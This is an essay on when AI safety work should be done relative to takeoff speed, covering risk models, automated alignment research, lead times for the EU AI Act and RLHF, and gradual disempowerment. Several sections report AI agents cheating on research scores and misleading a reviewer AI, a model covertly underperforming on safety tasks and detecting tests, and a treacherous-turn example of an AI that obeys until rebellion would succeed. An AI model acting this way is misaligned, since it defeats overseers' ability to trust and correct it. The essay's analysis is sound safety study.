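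The planner buys more safety over time because, as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have a better future to lose. A number called γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the example's value of 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar about a third as much as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner proved that if γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

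Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution do when countries develop. In the example, which starts in 1949, technology improves by 2% a year. The annual risk is about 0.1% today and begins to fall only around 2049. Until then, the planner spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard this as a potentially unappealing feature of their simple formula. If the first small sums spent on safety were extremely effective, the planner would start spending earlier.

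Even with an ideal planner, risk falls slowly. The formula implies that the decline in this example eventually settles at about 0.4% a year, so the risk takes around 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Growing wealth might therefore make people much safer over several centuries, but it would help little during a five-year takeoff.

A takeoff is also unlike the steady growth in the example. The formula gives the risk of living with a certain level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that if the danger comes instead from introducing new technologies, faster growth could raise or lower the total risk. If an AI takeoff compressed a century of inventions into a decade, the danger might come mainly from introducing them.

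The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper reports three objections. The first is that Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of risk, although the worst dangers more plausibly come from technology. The others are that more spending on safety might not reduce the risk enough, and that real societies might not behave as well as the ideal planner.

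In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism. They still assume β is larger than α, which means people can always reduce the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If α were at least as large as β, people could reduce the risk only by consuming less than before. Safety researchers are trying to find out whether safety spending works this well against advanced AI, so the model cannot be used to answer that question.

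The objection about real societies matters most for deferring safety work, because actual governments and companies would then have to do it. They may be rich enough to pay for safety and still choose not to, especially if they are competing with one another. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since regulation and preparation for smaller disasters also reduce the risk. They add that three hundred years ago people spent nothing on it, because hardly anyone had imagined that humanity could destroy itself.

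## Leaving the work to later AI systems

Wei Dai argued that talented researchers, unlike money, can't be saved up for later, but AI systems may change that. If a company could run thousands of copies of an AI as good as its best safety researchers, it could do a lot of work in a short takeoff, without years of hiring and training. Someone who expects takeoff to last only a few years might therefore still want to leave most safety research until AI can do it.

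In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) called leaving the work to later AI systems the AI companies' main strategy for alignment. The companies' own researchers are more cautious but are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. *TASTE*, also from Anthropic (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), says that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI research outpaces people's ability to reduce the risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that AI might have to take on more of the safety work if progress accelerates. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a plan for an imaginary AI developer called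 Magma. In one of the outcomes that would complete the plan, AI takes over both AI development and safety work, and the human technical staff can retire.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls last-minute work of this kind "endgame safety". In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), he accepted that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check an AI's code for bugs before the code exists. But he rejected this as a reason to move resources from present research to later research. Later researchers will know more about how the dangerous systems work and may have early versions to test. They will also be in a hurry, because a less careful developer may release its own system if they wait. They might see a failure clearly and still not know how to fix it, or train a deceptive system in a way that only makes it better at not getting caught. If the solution is to start again with a different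 kind of AI, they will not have time.

Byrnes also pointed out that nobody can hire an unlimited number of good people quickly. AI labour is a good answer to that problem, because a company can copy a capable AI researcher immediately. But AI labour does nothing about a careless rival, and it helps with a late redesign only if the AI can do the redesign before the rival finishes.

### Why equal speed-ups are not enough

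The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, described two competing feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). Better AI speeds up research on making AI more capable, while safe access to better AI speeds up safety work. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. AI labour could help by finding ways to build more capable systems safely, tracking how dangerous they are, or making it easier for people to hold development back.

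If AI speeds up safety and capability research tenfold, each calendar month produces ten months' worth of each, and safety research gains nothing relative to capability research. Suppose superintelligence needs ten more years of capability research at the old human pace, and making it safe needs eight years of safety research.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Superintelligence arrives after | Safety work finishes after | Safety work is |
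|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | Human pace | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years early |
| 10 times | 10 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 2.4 months early |
| 10 times | 5 times | 12 months | 19.2 months | 7.2 months late |
| 5 times | 10 times | 24 months | 9.6 months | 14.4 months early |

In this example, the safety work finishes in time only if its speed-up factor is at least 80% of the factor for capability work. If both go ten times faster, the safety work still finishes first, but the margin shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. That may be too short for a government to pass a law or for a company to run a long trial.

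A fast takeoff does more damage if AI can do capability research before it can do safety research. Suppose that, without AI's help, superintelligence would take ten years of capability research and making it safe would take eight years of safety research. AI speeds up only capability research for the first six months, then speeds up both equally. If the speed-up is twofold, one year's worth of capability research gets done in those six months, and the safety research still finishes nine months before superintelligence arrives. If the speed-up is tenfold, five years' worth gets done in those six months, and superintelligence arrives six months later, with only five and a half years' worth of safety research done.

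Developers could make up that shortfall by pausing capability research for three months, because safety research at ten times the old pace would produce the missing two and a half years of work in that time. This is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on restraint, the subject of his separate essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. But even a short pause may be hard to agree on. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute who expects superintelligence in two to three years, told the interviewer Tom Reed that only a small number of company heads and national leaders would have to coordinate. However, he said the company heads were willing to slow down only if others did too.

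The share of AI labour that goes to safety can matter as much as the speed of that labour. A company with 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers might gain AI labour equal to another 9,000 people. If it keeps the same split, both kinds of research grow tenfold. If it gives a third of the AI labour to safety, safety research grows 31-fold, because it starts from a small base, and capability research still grows almost eightfold. This calculation overstates the growth by assuming that ten times as many researchers do ten times as much work. Safety experiments would also need a share of the company's chips.

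A commenter on Byrnes's essay used the same reasoning to suggest that automation might be safer if it came sooner. If three companies had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. If five less careful companies caught up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth. This argument works only if the companies direct their AI as the commenter assumed and the AI can already do useful alignment research.

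### Safety research with a measurable goal

AI can already do some alignment research well when the goal is measurable. Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of research, costing about $18,000.

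*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source does not support. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote up each method before seeing its results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model on several tests of the fault. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger AI, and a method did not count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

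The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

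The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But cheap repetition is a real advantage of AI labour, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

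Deferral also depends on AI being able to help align systems more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten faults. Nobody has shown that the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

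These problems are also unusually convenient because each training run takes only half an hour. An agent can complete at most 96 such runs in 48 hours, but only one if a fault takes two days to appear. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when AI works on its own for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

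### Judging which research is worth doing

Much safety research has no score to improve. Researchers may have to predict the risks of systems that do not exist yet, or work out whether a model is being deceptive, which depends on what it believes and intends. They also have to decide which projects are worth their time.

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test this last kind of judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers were highly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the scorers about which proposal was better 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, while Claude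 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance.

With so few pairs, each score could be wrong by about ten points in either direction, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is slight. The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. The models had no such discussion. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions.

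AI's judgement looks much better when the problem is fixed and has a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

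The contrast with TASTE probably has more to do with whether a task has a score than with whether it is capability or safety research, since AI also did well on the safety problems that Chen and colleagues set. This still counts against leaving safety to AI if important safety questions lack a score more often than capability questions do. Companies can usually measure whether a new model is more capable, so AI may take over much of capability research first. In the earlier example, a six-month delay was enough to make the safety work finish too late.

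### The circularity objection

Safety research is partly meant to establish whether an AI is trustworthy, so people who left the research to an AI would have to rely on its work before they knew whether they could trust it. An AI with goals of its own could sabotage the research. An honest AI could also make mistakes that nobody notices.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) focuses on honest mistakes. It criticises a plan in which AI agents help build a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. The agents gradually take over more of the research, and people give them the main responsibility once they outperform humans at every relevant task. The paper argues that this could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages anything.

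Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. If three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same one in ten.

Human reviewers may struggle too. Researchers at Arcadia Impact found that each automated research run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, people who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The AI agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score and often misunderstood what a task was for.

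Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so this rate is weak evidence about an AI that does. There is already some evidence of more deliberate behaviour. frmsaul reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research tasks. According to Transformer, the same model could tell when people were testing it, so it was hard to know whether good results meant it was safe.

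Carlsmith answers the circularity objection by arguing that people do not have to trust AI with everything at once. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he set the goal of building an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He called this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Before reaching that goal, people could start by using AI for experimental research, where results are easier to check. They could then use AI for a huge amount of work on better ways to check research that has no clear measure of success, such as methods for supervising AI's answers, seeing how a model reaches them, or detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. frmsaul adds that people can give even an AI they do not trust problems whose answers are easy to verify, which would free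 human researchers to work on the rest.

These are good reasons to think the circle is not hopeless, but each step takes time. If building, testing and correcting one generation of AI researchers takes three months, a two-year takeoff allows eight rounds and a six-month takeoff allows two. People would also need reliable ways to check the first generation before depending on it, so they cannot wait for AI to develop those checks. Carlsmith himself considers cases in which neither humans alone nor an alignment MVP can solve the problem in time.

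### What an aligned superintelligence could settle later

Alignment is only one of the problems a takeoff could bring. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also consider new weapons, seizures of power, the treatment of AI systems that may have minds, and the ownership of resources in space. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could find better answers to many of these problems than anyone can now, so people who worked out detailed answers today would often be wasting their time, much as Hanson fears.

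MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave everything to superintelligence, partly because some problems will arise before it exists. AI might help someone design a dangerous pathogen years before it can protect everyone from one. A small group might also use less advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had been counting on.

Other problems may be solvable only before superintelligence arrives. For example, countries might agree to share the resources of space while none knows which will be able to reach them first. Once one country has a clear lead, it has much less reason to agree, and a superintelligence that served its government might advise against agreeing.

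The same difficulty arises in deciding how much authority to give a superintelligence. In December 2026, Mowshowitz described a growing debate about this in *AI #197*. Many participants did not want to hand the future over to AI, but Mowshowitz thought there would be very strong pressure to do so once superintelligence existed, and that opponents of a handover still needed a workable alternative. They could ask an aligned superintelligence to design one, but they would then be relying on its judgement about how much authority it should have.

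## Work that has to start early even if takeoff is slow

Toby Ord expected research on a distant danger to lose most of its value if done too soon, but thought other kinds of work were worth more the earlier they happened. His *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives four reasons for starting early, none of which depends on a fast takeoff.

In "The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk", Toby Ord called one kind of work that should start early "course setting". A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues, so it should look for its mistakes early. For example, it might be training many specialists in a single risk when it needs people who can move from one risk to another.

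Another reason to start early is self-improvement. Students usually get their degrees at the start of a career so that they have more years to use them. Similarly, an organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits for longer if it does so early.

Early work can also increase the number of people working on a problem. Ord thought that an hour spent persuading others to join a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, because some of the recruits would recruit others. He expected such a movement to grow by a double-digit percentage each year until it had reached the people who were easiest to persuade. At 20% a year, it would grow only threefold in six years and would take about 25 years to grow a hundredfold. The hundredfold return therefore requires roughly as much time as Ord, writing in 2014, expected to have.

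The last reason is serial depth, the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Research can require many such steps if researchers can't frame the next question until they have answered the previous one. A project with ten six-month stages of this kind takes five years however many people work on it, so money that arrives late in a takeoff might not get it finished in time.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, meaning how much of the work has to be done in sequence. He did not know how many years ahead researchers would have to start, and the examples he found in writing about business suggested a couple of years at most. Needing a two-year head start is a weak reason to begin work now on a danger thirty years away, especially if the early work may address the wrong problem.

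He guessed that work on growth or on finding a better direction could be ten times as valuable if people did it straight away. If he was right about this and about the tenfold loss on specific research, an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 would have been a hundred times as valuable as an hour spent on specific research. He recommended spending more of the following decade on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later decades.

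He made exceptions for some early research, which would be needed to find out whether a risk was credible or to win the respect of academics who might later join in. A reader who replied to the post in 2014 went further, arguing that a movement needs real research to gather around because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

### Whether the advice proved right

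In January 2026 Toby Tremlett featured Ord's post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He asked whether the movement had made good use of the decade since the post, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research.

Only a few people explained their answers. One thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and that other projects had several times drained resources from organisations that were good at growth. Another thought it could have learned from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages Harvard students to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third thought that people who expected AI very soon had more influence on the discussion than their view deserved. These comments suggest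 that some readers thought the movement had put too little into growth.

The history of AI gives a reason to doubt that more research should have waited. Ord's schedule would have moved the emphasis to specific research in about 2024. But researchers began developing a method of training large neural networks on human judgements in 2017, and by 2024 OpenAI and its competitors had built their main products with it. This work fits Ord's exceptions, since it taught researchers a lot about the problem and drew many others into the field, but anyone who strictly followed his general advice would have postponed it.

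Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argues that people working on the transition to advanced AI probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results. His own view of slow projects has become more favourable since AI began to look close. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because planning, writing and publishing one and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years. But he puts the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at only about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

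The same essay gives AI governance as an example of a field's growth. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. A government that had waited until 2026 to look for such people could not have trained them in a few months.

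### How long two pieces of safety work took

Dated cases give a better idea of lead times than skyscrapers do. One is the method of learning from human feedback, which took a little over five years to get from its first large demonstration to a mass audience. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used it to teach AI systems to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. It worked in a loop:

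1. The AI tried out different actions.
2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network learned to predict the person's choices.
4. The AI practised whatever the second network predicted that people would prefer.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.

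Other researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, first to control the style of a text and then to write summaries. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, described how OpenAI had used the method on GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored what users wanted. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. They preferred the finished model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. The finished model also made up facts about half as often when it was supposed to use only the text it was given. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

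Five years may be longer than the work needed. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, there was no language model of that quality to train. A team that started from nothing in 2020 could have skipped the Atari games and might have finished in two or three years, which is close to the figure Ord took from business. But Christiano and colleagues list experiments with human feedback going back to 2009, so the full history is at least thirteen years long. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to adopt the method, because it made the company's products much more useful. Companies might take much longer to adopt a safeguard that only adds to their costs.

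The European Union's AI Act is a similar case in law. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024), and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). The law then came into force in stages.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree on a text | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
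| The law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The first bans apply, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

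High-risk systems include AI that sorts job applications or helps run power and water supplies. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a sixteen-month postponement. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents the change as a way to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive.

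Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. This is an example of serial depth, because experts could not finish the standards until legislators had agreed on the requirements, and companies wanted the standards before they redesigned their systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's round-up for November, reports that the first such standard, which covers quality management, has been published. By then, the original deadline for the high-risk rules had passed.

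The law will not have its full effect even once the new dates arrive. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can remain exempt unless its developer changes it significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the law, as saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 might remain exempt indefinitely. Public authorities have until the end of 2030, nearly ten years after the law was proposed, to make their older systems comply.

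The law's rules for general-purpose models moved faster. Governments added provisions on AI with many possible uses to their draft in December 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for models such as the one behind ChatGPT in June 2023. The rules applied from August 2025, less than three years after the governments' draft. Legislators could do this because they already had an unfinished AI law to which they could add rules for a new technology. Starting early therefore helped even though the Commission had not foreseen what the law would need to cover.

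### Comparing lead times with the length of takeoff

Alexander's scenarios give three windows for comparison. In his slow takeoff, AI takes fifty years to go from the level of an average human to Einstein's. In his moderate takeoff, it takes one year to reach Einstein's level and six to reach superintelligence. The table is based on the assumption that people begin work on the day the window opens and take as long as they did in the real cases.

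| Work | Lead time | Fifty years | Six years | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bans in the AI Act | 3 years 9 months | 46 years early | 2 years 3 months early | 2 years 9 months late |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months | 46 years early | 1 year 9 months early | 3 years 3 months late |
| Learning from human feedback, up to ChatGPT | 5 years 5 months | 45 years early | 7 months early | 4 years 5 months late |
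| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months | 43 years early | 7 months late | 5 years 7 months late |
| Rules for high-risk products | 7 years 3 months | 43 years early | 1 year 3 months late | 6 years 3 months late |

With a six-year window, small delays determine whether safety measures are ready in time. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied nine months before the window closed on the original timetable, but after the postponement they would apply seven months after it closed. A government that took a year to recognise the signal would also miss the deadline for learning from human feedback.

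In a fifty-year takeoff, lead times give almost no reason to start beforehand. Even three such laws passed one after another, each taking as long as the slowest part of the AI Act, would leave about 28 years. Lead times are a reason for early work mainly when a "slow" takeoff lasts several years rather than several decades.

Two cases are a small sample, and neither was an emergency. Legislators can act much faster when they are frightened, and a company can move researchers between projects within days. However, rushed laws and methods may be worse, and hurrying does little to speed up a standard that has to wait for another one.

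### Alexander's case for starting in 2015

The year before the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander wrote an essay arguing for safety work without assuming that human-level AI was near. He built the case from five statements.

| Statement | Alexander's confidence |
|---|---|
| Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI | Above 95% |
| Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level | Above 95% |
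| AI of that kind will eventually be so powerful that people's survival depends on its goals | Above 95% |
| Research done now can improve the chance of getting those goals right | About 50% |
| People should start now, because it would be unwise to wait for a clear and present need | About 50% |

If the last figure means a 50% chance that people should start now, given that useful research is possible, the chance that all five statements are true is between 21% and 25%. So Alexander was far from certain that early work was worthwhile, but he thought it was worth trying because the stakes were so high and the cost so low. He estimated that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as everyone in history had spent on AI risk.

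His readers mostly accepted the first three statements and disputed the others. They compared AI safety to computer hacking, a serious problem that nobody has fully solved. They suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so German spies couldn't read them. Safety research from 2015, they argued, might look just as foolish to later engineers.

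Alexander replied that he was not asking anyone to write code for an AI built in 2075. He wanted researchers to understand broad problems that would affect many kinds of mind, whatever their design. He gave three examples:

- **Wireheading.** An AI that learns from rewards might find a way to give itself the reward without doing the task, much as people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain press the button thousands of times an hour.
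- **Strange decisions.** An AI that multiplies probabilities by rewards could be manipulated by anyone who promised it an enormous reward, however unlikely. This is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible gain is so large.
- **The evil genie.** An AI might carry out an order in a way that its owner would hate, such as ending world hunger by killing everyone who is hungry.

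A problem related to wireheading has since become common. AI systems often find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted, though they rarely tamper with the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting human judgements throughout training, partly to stop their AI from exploiting weaknesses in the network that predicted those judgements. In 2026, research agents in Anthropic's experiments sometimes resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. Alexander only partly predicted this problem, because his essay already mentioned a program that was supposed to evolve useful code but instead changed its own score to a huge number.

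The evil genie problem has appeared in a different form. Ouyang and colleagues called the original goal of language models misaligned because predicting the next word of a web page is different from helping a user. But current models usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request, and they seldom fail by taking it too literally. Alexander allowed for this when he wrote that an AI might understand people's intentions and still have to be built to care about them. The Pascal's Wager problem has played little part in the failures of real systems so far.

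There is also some evidence that abstract work helped later engineers. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites Bostrom's book and an article by Russell, among other sources, for the concern that AI systems may have the wrong objectives. It also describes its method as a special case of a framework by Russell's colleagues, in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it does not know. These citations do not prove that the method depended on the abstract work, and the most similar earlier methods came from ordinary machine learning papers. Still, the comparison with Turing's punch cards now seems too pessimistic about general ideas, though it may be fair for detailed plans for machines that nobody has designed.

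Alexander argued in part that hard problems can take longer to solve than the time available. The surveyed experts' date of 2040 left 25 years, while philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a solution that worked in every case. In 1956 the founders of AI research allowed two months for progress on problems that included human language, and the work took decades. If a safety problem takes that long, people who start on it when takeoff begins could run out of time even if takeoff is fairly slow.

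### The treacherous turn

Alexander's most important reason not to wait was that experience with weaker AI could mislead people. He took the idea from Bostrom, who called it the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then very differently once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

This can happen without any change in what the AI wants. Suppose somebody tells an AI to bring about peace. While it has no more power than a person, its best option is to negotiate, and everyone approves. If it later controls thousands of nuclear weapons, it may have a quicker way to end all conflict. Alexander compared this to heroin. Animal brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without protection against the drug, because no animal could make it. Rats had the weakness all along, but it did harm only after humans learned enough chemistry to make heroin.

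An AI could also behave well only because a rebellion would probably fail. Suppose it values a successful rebellion at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 20. It does best to obey as long as its chance of success is below 20%. Versions of the AI with a 1%, 5% and 15% chance would pass every behavioural test, while the next version, with a 25% chance, would rebel. Developers who judged the next version by the earlier ones would wrongly expect it to obey, and a slower takeoff would only give them a longer record of good behaviour.

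People who expect gradual progress can reasonably reply that the AI in this example knows its chances exactly, while real systems make mistakes, and weak ones make more of them. If a hundred systems wanted to rebel and each had a 5% chance of overestimating itself, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would try too soon and fail, giving its developers a real case to study. Engineers are also more likely to understand what has changed between systems if the steps are smaller. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research, long before any AI was powerful enough to take over. These cases fit the expectation that bad behaviour will appear early.

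The 99% figure holds only if the hundred systems make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model might all wait. Developers also tend to train away the failures they see. This may remove the underlying goal or, as Steven Byrnes warned, leave it in place and teach the AI to be more careful. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

Gradual progress probably exposes many faults while they are small, including most of those that come from incompetence. It gives much less protection against an AI that knows when it is being tested. To deal with that case, researchers need ways to find out an AI's aims without relying on its behavior, and they need them before the threshold. If such methods take as long to develop as learning from human feedback did, researchers would have to start at least five years before the threshold, and nobody knows when it will come. This is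 a stronger reason for early technical work than serial depth alone, because it applies even if takeoff lasts for decades.

### Many small steps

A slow takeoff also creates dangers. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that a spreading chain reaction was unlikely. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later checked whether their collider could destroy the Earth and found no basis for any conceivable threat. Each case involved one machine and one moment when someone would switch it on, so it was obvious who should do the calculation and when.

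In a slow takeoff, each AI system is only a little more capable than one that people already use safely, so there seems to be no special reason to examine it. Suppose developers release two major systems a year for fifty years, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Every release looks reasonable by itself, but the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 39%.

People may also become less careful over time. After thirty years without a disaster, anyone who warns about the next system will seem to have been wrong for thirty years. By then hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on AI, and switching it off would be a disaster too. Countries have given up technologies before, but usually because the harm was already visible or they lost little by doing so.

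The calculation treats the risk of each release as fixed, although Ng's comparison with aviation suggests that experience should reduce it. Governments can also require a review of every system, whether or not it looks unusual, but they would have to word the rule carefully. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already in use comes under the new rules only if its developer changes its design significantly, so a long series of minor changes might never trigger them. Requiring reviews at fixed intervals would avoid that problem, and the requirement would be easier to introduce before people got used to doing without it.

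### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could lose control even if no AI ever disobeyed an order. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this possibility gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied.

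The changes can also reinforce one another. A company that earns most of its income from AI can spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour AI. A government that depends on the company for revenue has a reason to agree, and AI-written news and entertainment may persuade the public that nothing is wrong. The result may resemble countries that live on oil, where rulers who can pay for an army without taxing their citizens often give them little say in government.

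Suppose that 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work, and that the share falls by two percentage points a year. It would reach 10% after 35 years. No single budget would look like a turning point, so a campaign to protect people's influence would have no obvious date to begin. It would also get harder each year, because workers would have less to withhold by striking. Alexander's case for waiting assumed that later people would be better placed to do the work than people are today. In this scenario they would be richer and better informed but have less power to make anyone listen.

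One reply is that people have sources of influence other than their usefulness. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on earnings and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians in democracies take great care not to offend them. People could also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that run AI. If each person had a reliable AI adviser, it could warn them that their position was weakening and help them organise.

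These protections are real, but most depend on arrangements people make while they still have power. Pensioners are safe partly because they live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Shares are useful only as long as courts enforce shareholders' rights, and millions of people own none. The advisers would also have to serve their users rather than the companies that built them, and ensuring this is itself a problem for safety research. Legislators could strengthen all three protections in much less than 35 years if they began early in the period.

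### Raymond Arnold's argument about smooth takeoffs

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, extends the argument to a takeoff that goes well in most respects. In his scenario, superintelligent AI is moderately kind, researchers learn a lot from experiments on systems near human level, and defensive technology stops any single AI from suddenly taking over. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no world authority controls development. He guesses that most biological humans would still die out, or have to become something else, within ten to eighty years.

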